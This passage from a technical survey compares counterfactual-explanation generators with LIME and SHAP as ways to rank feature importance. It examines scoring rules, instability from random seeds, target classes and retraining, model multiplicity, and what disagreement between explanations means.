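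The sufficiency test is also stricter than the definition behind it. Mothilal and Tan define sufficiency as the probability that the decision stays the same when one feature is held fixed and the others vary, but their test uses an algorithm that searches for exceptions. If fixing a feature preserved the decision in 99% of situations, its measured sufficiency could still be zero, because the algorithm might find the other 1%. The low scores therefore show that a decision can usually be reversed without changing a given top feature, not that the feature has little influence.

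The generator also affects the result. On LendingClub, sufficiency was higher with the Wachter generator than with DiCE when each case needed more than one counterfactual. This was because the Wachter generator often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals with the top feature fixed, and the formula counts such failures as sufficiency.

### Predicting hospital admission

Mothilal and Tan repeated the comparison on a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. It uses 222 features: 13 from triage, nine demographic ones such as race and insurance status, and 200 yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints. They explained its predictions for 200 patients.

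DiCE ranked triage features highest, LIME ranked complaints highest, and SHAP ranked demographic features highest. The triage and demographic features each had an average rank better than 80th under DiCE, while LIME ranked both groups lower. The DiCE and SHAP rankings would raise doubts about a conclusion someone could draw from LIME alone, that the network relies mostly on medical complaints and treats demographic groups fairly.

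SHAP's result depends partly on how ties are handled. SHAP gave many complaints a score close to zero, and Mothilal and Tan gave tied features the worst of the tied ranks. For example, if 150 features tied for last place, all would rank 222nd rather than 147.5, the average of the tied ranks. This rule made complaints look less important under SHAP than average ranks would have.

DiCE's scores have different weaknesses. It was asked for eight counterfactuals per patient but found all eight for only 53 of the 200 patients. Even if DiCE often changes a demographic feature, that change may not have been needed, because the triage changes in the same counterfactual may have been enough to reverse the prediction. A more direct test of fairness would let the generator change only the nine demographic features and count how many predictions it could reverse.

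LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation on this dataset, though they agreed closely on the two eight-feature datasets. DiCE correlated more with LIME than with SHAP, and with six or eight counterfactuals its correlation with SHAP was zero. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature alone produced almost twice as many valid counterfactuals as changing its first or second. This was because LIME ranked the triage nurse's severity rating third for about 26% of patients, and changing that rating often changed the prediction.

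The case shows how much the choice of explanation method can affect conclusions about a model. But Mothilal and Tan used only DiCE, so it isn't evidence about different generators. They left out the Wachter generator because it can have difficulty finding several distinct counterfactuals.

### Dividing the credit within one counterfactual

Change frequency gives every changed feature in a counterfactual the same credit. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, proposed CounterShapley, which divides the change in the model's score among the features in the change set. Let $\delta$ be the change set, $K$ its size, and $M(V)$ the model's score after only the features in $V$ have taken their new values. The CounterShapley value of feature $i$ is

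$$\varphi_i=\sum_{V\subseteq\delta\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|V|!\,(K-|V|-1)!}{K!}\,\big(M(V\cup\{i\})-M(V)\big).$$

This is the amount that changing feature $i$ adds to the score, averaged over every possible order of changes. The values sum to the counterfactual's score minus the factual instance's score.

In one example, a model rejects a credit card applicant with a score of 0.20. The score would be 0.95 if the applicant were 28 instead of 20 and earned $4,000 instead of $1,200. Suppose the higher salary alone would raise the score to 0.40 and the higher age alone to 0.35.

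| Order of changes | Added by salary | Added by age |
|---|---|---|
| Salary first | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Age first | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.35** |

Salary gets 53.3% of the total and age gets 46.7%, as Meulemeester and colleagues report. Most of the increase comes from whichever feature changes second, so relying on any single order of changes would be misleading.

They also propose a faster, greedy score, which repeatedly makes the change that raises the model's score most and credits each feature with the increase at its step. This score and CounterShapley can rank the same changes differently. In an example with four changed features, the greedy score gives salary the most credit, while CounterShapley gives 40.6% to sex and only 23.2% to salary, because salary has a large effect only after other features have changed. Both scores use the same counterfactual from the same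 generator, so the disagreement comes entirely from the scoring rule.

Meulemeester and colleagues compared CounterShapley with LIME and SHAP on simple artificial data, using counterfactuals from NICE. In one test, a random forest was trained on three informative features and three random ones. All three methods gave the informative features more weight on average and ranked them in the same order. But SHAP and LIME gave every feature a nonzero score in every explanation. CounterShapley gave the informative features nonzero scores in 84%, 36% and 31% of explanations, and the random ones in 3% to 7%, because it assigns zero to any feature that NICE leaves unchanged.

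Another test used two features that separate the classes into four quadrants. When the quadrants were equal in size, SHAP and LIME gave each feature about the same importance everywhere. CounterShapley gave more importance to whichever feature needed the smaller change to cross the boundary.

CounterShapley works with any counterfactual generator. Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrate it with NICE, DiCE and a gradient-based method called ALIBIC, but they use a different dataset for each, so the results don't show whether the three generators would lead to the same scores.

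In *BoXoR-C*, Maratea and Lugubre give a DiCE example from the Adult data in which the counterfactual changes a person's occupation, even though the other changes are enough to reverse the prediction. Change frequency would still count occupation. They explain that a score called BoCSoR avoids this by counting a changed feature only if restoring its original value returns the case to its original class. If no smaller subset of the changes would reverse the decision, every changed feature passes this test. The BoCSoR rule and change frequency can therefore differ only for generators that make more changes than they need.

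*Refining Counterfactual Explanations with Joint-Distribution-Informed Shapley Towards Actionable Minimality* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) uses Shapley values to reduce the number of changes in any generator's output. In its experiments, far fewer changes often achieved similar outcomes. Two generators' change sets may therefore differ partly because they include unnecessary changes.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Dervovic and Long, 2021) replaces SHAP's usual background data with counterfactuals for the case being explained. With a single counterfactual, this gives the same values as CounterShapley but with the opposite sign, because the two methods measure the same difference in score in opposite directions. With several, these SHAP scores can also change with the generator, because they depend on which counterfactuals it supplies.

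### Frequencies for one case, a region and a whole dataset

*FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) calculates change frequency for a single case, a group of similar cases and a whole dataset. For continuous features, it can also ignore changes smaller than a chosen share of the feature's range.

One test of FLEX used a random forest that predicts the severity of traffic accidents in Addis Ababa. DiCE generated ten counterfactuals for each of 200 severe accidents, with features such as the driver's age and sex held fixed. The table compares how often the counterfactuals changed each feature, on average, with SHAP's ranking of the features.

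| Feature | Change frequency | FLEX rank | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | 0.34 | 1 | 3 |
| Cause of accident | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| Type of junction | 0.29 | 3 | 1 |
| Type of collision | 0.28 | 4 | 6 |
| Vehicle movement | 0.23 | 5 | 4 |
| Weather | 0.22 | 6 | 7 |
| Pedestrian movement | 0.22 | 7 | 9 |
| Light conditions | 0.20 | 8 | 5 |
| Road surface | 0.10 | 9 | 8 |

Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. Both have the same top three features, which would happen with probability 1/84 if the nine features were ranked at random. The order within the top three is less certain. The standard deviation across accidents is about 0.24, so each average has a standard error of about 0.017, and the difference between 0.34 and 0.33 is smaller than that.

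FLEX and SHAP also agreed on the top three of 11 features for a model that approves loans, with credit score far ahead at 0.76 and loan term next at 0.20. The correlation is 0.75 over all 11 features but only 0.33 over the eight below the top three. As with the loan grade on LendingClub, much of the agreement comes from a few features that stand out. FLEX's threshold matters here too, because the counterfactuals often changed the credit score only slightly, so a higher threshold lowers its frequency.

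The regional results are less reliable. Keshtmand and colleagues formed each region from one accident and its four nearest neighbours. The regional frequencies correlated with those for the whole dataset at 0.35 among experienced drivers and 0.50 among inexperienced ones. They conclude that importance differs between regions. But with only nine features, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with true values from about −0.41 to 0.82, and 0.50 with values from about −0.25 to 0.87.

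Keshtmand and colleagues also describe the region of experienced drivers inconsistently. They first name type of junction as the largest contributor there, and later name vehicle movement. In their figures, the counterfactuals changed the type of collision more often (50% of the time) than the type of junction (44%).

Other studies with a single generator also found agreement. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) compares the average size of each feature's change with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy drops when a feature's values are shuffled. The two measures were very similar on all the datasets, and some of the main differences came from limits on which changes the generator could make.

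*A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment* reports how often each feature changed in counterfactuals generated by Permute Attack. The features that changed most often were largely those near the top of earlier rankings. Like the FLEX results, these show that counterfactual scores can match other measures of importance when averaged over many cases. They don't show that a second generator would produce the same scores.

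### Comparing successful and failed counterfactuals

CID, the score by Conti and colleagues, compares a feature's values in altered cases that reverse the decision with those in cases that fail to. If $p$ and $q$ are the smoothed distributions for the two groups, the score is

$$d_1(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}.$$

This is 0 if the two curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It generalises one minus the Jaccard similarity from sets to curves. CID and change frequency can easily differ. If the generator changes a feature often but in the same way in successes and failures, the feature has a high change frequency but a low CID score.

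Conti and colleagues tested CID on a logistic regression for diabetes and a random forest for heart disease, using DiCE's random search to generate the counterfactuals. They measured the overlap between the top four features chosen by CID, DiCE's change frequency, SHAP and LIME. The diabetes data have eight features, so two random lists of four would share half their features on average. The heart data usually have 13, which would make chance agreement about 31%. In the corrected columns, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement.

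| Pair | Diabetes | Corrected | Heart | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| DiCE and LIME | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| DiCE and SHAP | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| CID and SHAP | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| CID and LIME | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| CID and DiCE | 0.46 | −0.08 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

CID and change frequency are both computed from DiCE's counterfactuals, but they agree only about as much as expected by chance. Change frequency agrees much better with LIME, which doesn't use counterfactuals. In this experiment, changing the scoring rule affected the top features more than replacing counterfactuals with LIME did.

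Conti and colleagues see CID's low agreement as a sign that it provides complementary information. Chance-level agreement could also mean that its rankings are mostly noise, and there is some evidence for both views. When they repeated the calculation 100 times for one case from each dataset, the CID scores varied more than the change frequencies.

However, CID did well in a test that replaces features with their average values, starting with the most important, and measures how far the model's predicted probability falls. It scored 0.54 on the diabetes data, compared with 0.13 for SHAP and LIME and 0.05 for DiCE. On the heart data it tied with LIME at about 1.8. The test's formula averages differences between probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the published values are probably sums. This wouldn't change the order of the methods on either dataset. These results would be surprising if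 CID's rankings were only noise.

In an appendix, Conti and colleagues compared two search methods under the same score, CID. They replaced DiCE's random search with its genetic search and recalculated CID for 100 cases. The top-four agreement between the two versions was only 0.16 on both datasets. On the diabetes data, the two lists therefore shared 0.64 features on average, while random lists would share two.

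This looks like strong evidence that the search method matters, but it is hard to interpret. Conti and colleagues point out that top-four agreement is sensitive to small shifts in the scores. However, small shifts would only lower agreement towards chance, and the agreement here is far below chance. The two searches would have to favour largely opposite features to agree this little.

The same thing happened when they kept the random search and changed only the type of smoothing. On the diabetes data, agreement between their standard smoothing and two alternatives was 0.24 and 0.27, while agreement between the two alternatives was 0.60. All the below-chance figures involve the standard version, so an error in how its rankings were stored or compared is a plausible cause. Until someone repeats the calculation, the 0.16 figure is weak evidence of how much the two search methods disagree.

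## Variation from random seeds, target classes and retrained models

Two generators can select different features for the same case because each is unstable. Suppose the sets of features selected in two runs of one generator on the same applicant have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.5, and the average between that generator and another is 0.45. Most of the apparent disagreement between the generators then also occurs between runs of the first one alone. Without repeated runs, a researcher would see only the 0.45 and could attribute all of the disagreement to a difference between methods.

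At least four things can change what a counterfactual generator returns: its random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), the number of counterfactuals requested, the target class, and retraining of the classifier.

### Random seeds and the number of counterfactuals

According to *GLANCE* (2024), a framework for explaining many decisions at once, DiCE's random search picks features to change at random and tests whether the decision flips. A new seed can therefore produce a different set of changed features even if everything else stays the same. Brughmans and colleagues left LIME out of their 40-dataset study because of this kind of randomness, but they included DiCE's random search.

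Generating more counterfactuals makes change frequencies vary less between runs. If a generator changes a feature with probability $p$ in each of $k$ independent counterfactuals, the measured frequency has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. For example, if it changes income with probability 0.6 and debt, independently, with probability 0.4, debt ties with or outranks income in 24% of runs with ten counterfactuals, but in under 3% of runs with 50.

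Generators that reward diversity don't draw counterfactuals independently, though. Asking for more counterfactuals pushes them towards less obvious features, as happened with weekly working hours on Adult-Income, so it reduces the noise but can also change the ranking. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* keeps the numbers equal by setting DiCE to return one counterfactual, as most of the other generators in its comparison do. This is fair, but the noise can't be estimated from a single counterfactual.

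Averaging over many cases also reduces seed noise. When Mothilal and Tan varied DiCE's diversity weight, the average scores hardly changed. If each version had its own random starts, seed noise in those averages must have been small, and it probably doesn't explain the large gap between DiCE and the Wachter generator on German-Credit. An explanation for a single applicant doesn't benefit from this averaging. Even CID, which uses 100 altered cases per calculation, gave noticeably different scores when Conti and colleagues repeated the calculation for the same case.

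### The target class

The choice of target class can't affect the 40-dataset study, because with two classes a counterfactual has only one possible target. With ten classes, the target can determine which features have to change. Turning a handwritten 4 into a 9 mostly means closing the gap at the top, while turning it into a 1 means removing strokes. Two generators with different targets would change different pixels even if they searched in the same way.

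Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, tested five generators on nine neural network architectures, six for classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) and three for classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10). They used each generator to try to change the classification of 100 images to every other class. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of images for which at least one attempt succeeded.

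| Generator | MNIST, all targets | MNIST, at least one | CIFAR-10, all targets | CIFAR-10, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Min-Edit | 61.7% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 99.0% |
| alibi-CF | 60.6% | 76.6% | 91.7% | 100% |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 67.2% | 100% | 65.8% | 100% |

A test with one convenient target per image could therefore make PIECE look almost three times as successful on MNIST. Its success also depended on the pair of digits, as it turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Some failures were timeouts, but the gap remained when Kareem and colleagues excluded them (78% against 17%).

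Kareem and colleagues measured success, running time, size of change and plausibility, but not which pixels changed, so their results don't show whether the generators agree on features. Their counterfactuals would also be hard to use for that comparison, because the two alibi generators explained networks built in one software library and the other three explained networks built in another. For all but one architecture, they trained the two versions separately, and the accuracies differed by up to 5.3 percentage points. A difference between an alibi generator and PIECE could therefore come from the network.

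### Retraining the classifier

In a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models*, Emekçi (2026) measured how much DiCE's counterfactuals change when only the classifier's training seed changes. The thesis covers one dataset, of diabetes patients in 130 US hospitals. Emekçi trained five XGBoost models (ensembles of decision trees) with the same data and settings to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of 50 patients, DiCE generated three counterfactuals per model, or 750 in total. It could change only four features: the numbers of days in hospital, laboratory tests, procedures and medications.

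| Measure | Formula | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model validity | $\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[m_k(x')=y^*]$ | 0.6475 | 0.606 to 0.687 |
| Feature-set consistency | $\lvert F_a\cap F_b\rvert/\lvert F_a\cup F_b\rvert$ | 0.5134 | 0.485 to 0.544 |
| Direction consistency | $\max(n^+,n^-)/(n^++n^-)$ | 0.8063 | 0.785 to 0.827 |
| Magnitude consistency | $1-\lvert\Delta_a-\Delta_b\rvert$ | 0.8450 | 0.829 to 0.860 |

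Cross-model validity is the share of the $K=5$ models $m_k$ that assign the counterfactual $x'$ to the desired class $y^*$. Feature-set consistency is the Jaccard similarity of two change sets from different models, averaged over all 90 such pairs per patient. For direction consistency, $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of the patient's counterfactuals that raise and lower a feature, and only features changed under at least two models are included. Magnitude consistency compares counterfactuals from different models that change the same feature in the same direction. Each $\Delta$ is the size of a change as a share of the feature's permitted range.

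The validity score includes the model each counterfactual was generated for, on which the counterfactual works by construction. Without that model, the average falls to about 0.56. Only 26.5% of the counterfactuals worked on all five models.

The average feature-set similarity of 0.51 is probably higher than chance would produce. If every counterfactual changed one of the four features at random, the average would be 0.25. It would be 0.39 with two features and 0.63 with three. Emekçi doesn't report how many features each counterfactual changed, but most probably changed fewer than three, because the median similarity was 0.33 and two sets of three features out of four always have a similarity of at least 0.5.

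Emekçi concludes that the models' counterfactuals differ mainly in which features they change, and that when they change the same feature, they largely match in direction and amount. The evidence for that match is weaker than the scores suggest. Direction consistency can't fall below 0.5, and five changes in random directions would average 0.69. For magnitude, random changes spread over a feature's full range would average 0.67. If a patient's value is in the middle of the range, it can move by at most half the range in either direction, so random magnitudes would average 0.83, close to the observed 0.845.

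Emekçi also gives no baseline from running DiCE twice on the same model. He attributes the differences to retraining because the generation settings were identical, but identical settings don't remove random choices. The thesis doesn't name the DiCE search method or say whether its seed was fixed. If the seed varied, some of the disagreement comes from DiCE's random choices. If the seed was the same for every model, DiCE may have tried similar changes each time, which would increase agreement.

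The intervals come from resampling the 50 patients 5,000 times, so they don't cover the uncertainty from having only five models and one dataset. The patients are also a selected group, since Emekçi screened 121 to get 50 for whom DiCE found three counterfactuals under every model.

Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), includes the missing baseline for another generator, CEM. Swamy trained five neural networks per online course to predict which students would pass, changing only the training seed, and then ran CEM five times on the best network, with a different CEM seed each time. For 100 students per course, the importance scores varied far more between networks than between runs of CEM. In one course, the time spent on videos in week 10 scored 0.34 under one network and 0 under another, although the networks were about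 equally accurate. LIME and SHAP scores varied considerably with both kinds of seed.

Other counterfactual generators may be less stable than CEM. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that many generators don't search exhaustively, so a small change in settings or seed can produce a substantially different result. Swamy's finding therefore may not hold for DiCE's random search, where changing the seed could matter as much as retraining the model.

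### When the counterfactual survives and when the ranking does

Retraining is one cause of model multiplicity, the existence of several models that perform about equally well but decide some cases differently. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists random seeds among its sources, along with noise in the data and choices made while building the model. Researchers call the collection of near-optimal models the Rashomon set. If $\hat L(\theta)$ is the training loss of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat\theta$ is the best model, the set contains every $\theta$ with

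$$\hat L(\theta)\le\hat L(\hat\theta)+\epsilon.$$

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes conflicting importance scores among the models in this set from counterfactuals that work for one model but fail for another. Either problem can occur without the other. In an example from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025), a loan applicant needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under an equally accurate one. The £5,000 increase fails under the second model, even though income is the feature to change in both cases. Conversely, a large raise might secure the loan under both models, even though the counterfactual generated for the second would be to pay off debt instead.

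*Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) describes three classifiers that all refuse a loan. Only the first would approve it if the applicant asked for less than £10,000, but all three would if the repayment period were longer than ten years. Each counterfactual changes one feature, so a generator that uses only the first classifier has no basis for choosing between them. If the counterfactual must also hold when the model is swapped for either of the others, only the change to the loan term qualifies.

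Most recent work tries to make counterfactuals survive. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) had already shown that a new seed or one changed training case could invalidate them, and that moving further from the original case wasn't a reliable remedy. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, approximate the Rashomon set by an ellipsoid around the best model. For a linear score and a required score of $t$, a counterfactual $x_c$ works for every model in the ellipsoid exactly when

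$$\hat\theta^\top x_c-\sqrt{2\epsilon\,x_c^\top H^{-1}x_c}\;\ge\;t.$$

The first term is the best model's score, and the second is the most by which any other model in the ellipsoid could lower that score. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from the best model. Where the loss rises slowly, the data leave the parameters uncertain and the second term is larger. A generator that has to meet this condition may therefore change different features from one that only has to achieve the desired prediction for the best model. For neural networks, the guarantee covers only variation in the last layer.

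Jabbari's *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) allows any finite collection of models, including models of different types. The method looks for the change within a fixed budget that does best on the least favourable model. A change that satisfies every model may not exist, either because the budget is too small or because the models share no approved region. In Jabbari's experiments, more diverse collections could make success much less likely.

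In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) steer counterfactuals towards regions with plenty of real cases, where models tend to agree. They tested the results on seven types of classifier. On Adult, a counterfactual worked for 90.1% of the classifiers on average, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method, though on the HELOC credit dataset their method was slightly behind (75.7% against 76.5%). They measured validity and distance, so a generator could do well on their test and still change different features after each retraining.

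Testing whether a ranking stays the same when the model is retrained requires a different measure. *Local MDI+* (2025), a paper on an attribution method for tree-based models, trains five random forests with different seeds and counts the distinct features that appear in the top ranks for each case. For the top five ranks, the count ranges from five, if all the forests agree, to 25, if no two forests share a feature. The same count would work for features ranked by change frequency.

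A ranking can be stable without describing the classifier well. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) selects features from coral data using either a neural network's gradients or a t-test. Across training seeds, the gradient-based selections overlapped no more than random ones (0.00 to 0.06 on Nogueira's index), while the t-test, which doesn't involve the network, scored a perfect 1.00. WIT could look stable for a similar reason. It uses the classifier only to identify which real cases are in another class, so it often returns the same neighbour after retraining even if the model has come to rely on other features.

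### Splitting the variation into parts

A study could measure these sources together by running every generator on every retrained model with several seeds. Everything else, including the target class, would stay the same. For one case and one feature, let $y_{gms}$ be the change frequency from generator $g$ on model $m$ with seed $s$. Then

$$y_{gms}=\mu+G_g+M_m+(GM)_{gm}+E_{gms}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $G_g$ is the effect of the generator and $M_m$ is the effect of the model. The interaction $(GM)_{gm}$ is non-zero if retraining affects some generators differently from others, and $E_{gms}$ is the variation from the seed alone.

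The following change frequencies for income are invented. Each cell has two runs with different seeds.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.5 |
| Generator B | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3 |

The overall average is 0.55, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.30. Analysis of variance divides this total among the sources of variation. Each source's share is its sum of squares, and its mean square is that share divided by its number of independent comparisons.

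| Source | Sum of squares | Share of total | Comparisons | Mean square | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.18 | 60.0% | 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Model | 0.02 | 6.7% | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0.02 | 6.7% | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Seed | 0.08 | 26.7% | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Retraining seems to account for 6.7% of the variation, but its mean square is no larger than the seed's, so we would expect seed noise alone to produce a share that large. The generator's mean square is 0.16 larger than the interaction's. Dividing that difference by the four runs per generator gives a variance of 0.04, so the generator accounts for two thirds of the estimated variation and the seed for the rest. But eight runs are far too few for a firm conclusion, because under the usual assumption of normally distributed effects, a generator mean square nine times the interaction's would occur by chance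 about one time in five.

For whole change sets, a researcher can compare pairs of runs that differ in only one respect. To compare generators A and B on one model, the researcher should first measure how similar each generator's results are to its own results under new seeds, then compare the average of those two figures with the similarity between A and B. The results should also report the two figures separately. NICE and WIT return the same counterfactual every time, so averaging either one's figure with that of a random search would hide how unstable the search is.

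## What disagreement says about the explanations

Two generators may change different features for the same refused applicant even after a study has accounted for random seeds and retraining. This disagreement could mean that at least one of the explanations is wrong. Researchers have also argued that each explanation gives part of the truth, that the two answer different questions, and that applicants benefit from having several options. More than one of these can be true of the same pair of explanations.

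### Whether one generator must be wrong

The argument that disagreement implies an error depends on two premises: one particular set of features drove the decision, and a correct explanation names exactly that set. If both are true, two generators that name different sets can't both be correct.

Brughmans and colleagues argue that a counterfactual can't be wrong, because its changes reverse the decision by definition. Anyone who can run the classifier can check this by entering the altered case, but the check only confirms that the changes work together. Suppose a classifier ignores an applicant's phone provider. If a raise alone would get her approved, a raise and a new phone provider would too, so both counterfactuals are valid. But the second would give the false impression that the phone provider mattered.

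The test behind the BoCSoR score can reveal such unnecessary changes by restoring one changed feature at a time. If this brings back the original decision, the change was necessary. Otherwise, the other changes were enough to reverse the decision.

Mothilal and Tan describe a model that is small enough to test by hand. It has three yes-or-no features and returns 1 if

$$0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.1x_3\ge 0.5$$

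and 0 otherwise. The case $(1,1,1)$ scores 0.6, so the decision is 1. Each row of the table is a valid counterfactual that sets some features to 0, and the last three columns give the decision after restoring one of them.

| Features set to 0 | Score | Restore $x_1$ | Restore $x_2$ | Restore $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.2 | 1 | | |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0.4 | | 1 | 1 |
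| $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ change together, the change to $x_2$ is unnecessary. When all three features change, each change looks unnecessary, because restoring any one feature leaves the decision at 0. But the changes can't all be unnecessary, because restoring all three features returns the decision to 1.

The remedy is to keep each successful restoration before trying the next, but the result then depends on the order. Restoring $x_1$ first leaves $x_2$ and $x_3$ changed, while restoring $x_2$ and then $x_3$ leaves only $x_1$ changed. Two generators that both changed all three features could therefore have no changed features in common after this clean-up.

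Fernández-Loría and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring a counterfactual explanation to be irreducible, which means that no smaller part of its change set would reverse the decision. Restoring features one at a time is enough to check this if adding changes never undoes a reversal. Otherwise, it can miss a smaller solution. Suppose a classifier returns 1 whenever an odd number of its three features equal 1. Setting all three to 0 reverses the decision for $(1,1,1)$, and restoring any one feature brings the original decision back, yet changing a single feature would have been enough. To rule out a smaller solution for a counterfactual with ten changes, a researcher may have to test all 1,022 smaller combinations.

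Passing the restoration test does show that a feature is a cause in one recognised sense. Mothilal and Tan use a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Under this definition, a feature's value is an actual cause of a decision if, in some setting of other features, that value gives the original decision and a different value doesn't. In the restoration test, the other changed features provide that setting.

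In the three-feature model, one generator could change only $x_1$ and another could change only $x_2$ and $x_3$. Their explanations would share no features, yet every changed feature would be an actual cause. The premise that one particular set of features drove the decision is therefore false for this model.

A defender of the premise could use a stricter definition, under which a feature is a cause only if changing it alone reverses the decision. Only $x_1$ meets that standard here. But some decisions would then have no cause at all. One is the earlier refusal of an applicant who had to fix both missed payments and high debts.

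### Partial accounts of the same decision

Brughmans and colleagues see each counterfactual as a simplified view of the classifier's logic. They take high disagreement as a sign that no single explanation captures the full complexity of a decision.

A case study by Fernández-Loría and colleagues supports this. They trained a logistic regression on 12 features of loans from Lending Club, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 23%. For several refused applicants, they listed every irreducible set of features that would reverse the refusal if those features took their average values. One applicant had 15 such sets, which together covered ten of the 12 features. Changing only the loan amount was enough, as was changing only her income. Two generators could therefore have returned explanations with no features in common, without either including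 an unnecessary change.

Another refused applicant had the same most important features according to SHAP, but only six irreducible sets. The two applicants shared only one set, which contained just the loan amount.

A partial explanation can still mislead. If a lender tells an applicant only that her loan was too large, she may conclude that her income played no part. Telling her that a smaller loan is one of several possible changes would help, but she still wouldn't know what the others are.

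Once an analyst has decided which new feature values are allowed, the classifier determines exactly which sets of features can reverse the decision. Finding every such set can take a lot of computation, because 20 features have 1,048,575 possible combinations. The analyst can skip any combination that contains a set already found, but the final list may still be too long to be useful to an applicant.

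### Different ranges of possible changes

A generator's objective and settings determine which altered cases it covers. Mothilal and Tan argue that different generators therefore measure a feature's importance over different sets of possible situations. Adding a reward for diversity, for example, changes the set. They say the choice should depend on the application.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement values can matter when the classifier, applicant and search procedure stay the same. Instead of average values, they used values predicted from the applicant's other features by regressions fitted to applicants the system would approve. The applicant with 15 irreducible sets then had only one, which contained just her income. The applicant with six also had only that set, although changing her income alone hadn't been enough to change the decision when average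 values were used.

| Second applicant | Compared with the average | Compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $16,122 higher | $123 higher |
| Annual income | $9,065 lower | $32,568 lower |

The loan amount more likely stopped mattering because the regression could predict it from the monthly instalment than because similar applicants had asked for similar amounts, which is the reason Fernández-Loría and colleagues give. All the loans had the same interest rate and a three-year term, so the instalment was always about 3.4% of the amount borrowed. The predicted amount would be close to the real one for almost anyone, however unusual the loan. The example still shows that the choice of replacement values can change which features appear in an explanation, but the new explanation isn't necessarily a better comparison with similar people.

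This argument leads to a testable prediction, which answers the objection that it could excuse any disagreement because any two generators differ in some setting. If two generators have the same objective, permitted changes and replacement values, and both search exhaustively, they should select the same features except where several solutions tie. Any other difference points to an incomplete search or a programming error.

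The low overlap between SEDC and NICE (sparsity) in the 40-dataset study is consistent with this view. A direct test would give both generators the same replacement values and check whether the overlap rises.

### Explaining a decision and explaining a score

Attribution methods usually explain a model's score, while a counterfactual explains the decision that depends on it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a feature can have the largest effect on the score and none on the decision. In their example, a system returns 1 if

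$$A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3\ge 1,$$

where each feature is 0 or 1. The case $(1,1,1)$ scores 22. SHAP gives $A_3$ a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 6. But $A_3$ can't affect the decision. If either $A_1$ or $A_2$ is 1, the score is at least 1 without it, and if both are 0, the score is 0 whatever its value.

A counterfactual generator that identifies $A_1$ and $A_2$ would give a different top feature from SHAP, and both explanations would be correct. The two kinds of explanation can differ even more in practice, because a decision may depend on more than one model. A lender might accept an applicant with a high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough, so explaining only the default score would leave out part of the decision.

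Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score removes only some of this mismatch. For the Lending Club applicant with 15 irreducible sets, Fernández-Loría and colleagues allowed only the loan amount and income to change. Changing either one was enough to get the loan, and SHAP gave each feature a weight of 0.5. They then lowered the highest acceptable probability of default by 2.5 percentage points. Now both features had to change, but SHAP still gave each a weight of 0.5.

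In the same example, two counterfactual generators can disagree because they aim for different scores. A generator that stops as soon as the probability of default falls to 23% would change one feature. A generator that aims for 20.5% to leave a safety margin would change both, so in effect it explains a stricter decision than the one the lender made.

### When different explanations help

Wachter and colleagues argue that several different counterfactuals are often more informative than the single closest one. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant could qualify with $5,000 more income or six more months in his job. If earning the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he would do better to wait. If he needs credit now and can move straight to a better-paid job, income is the more useful feature. The lender usually doesn't know which situation he is in.

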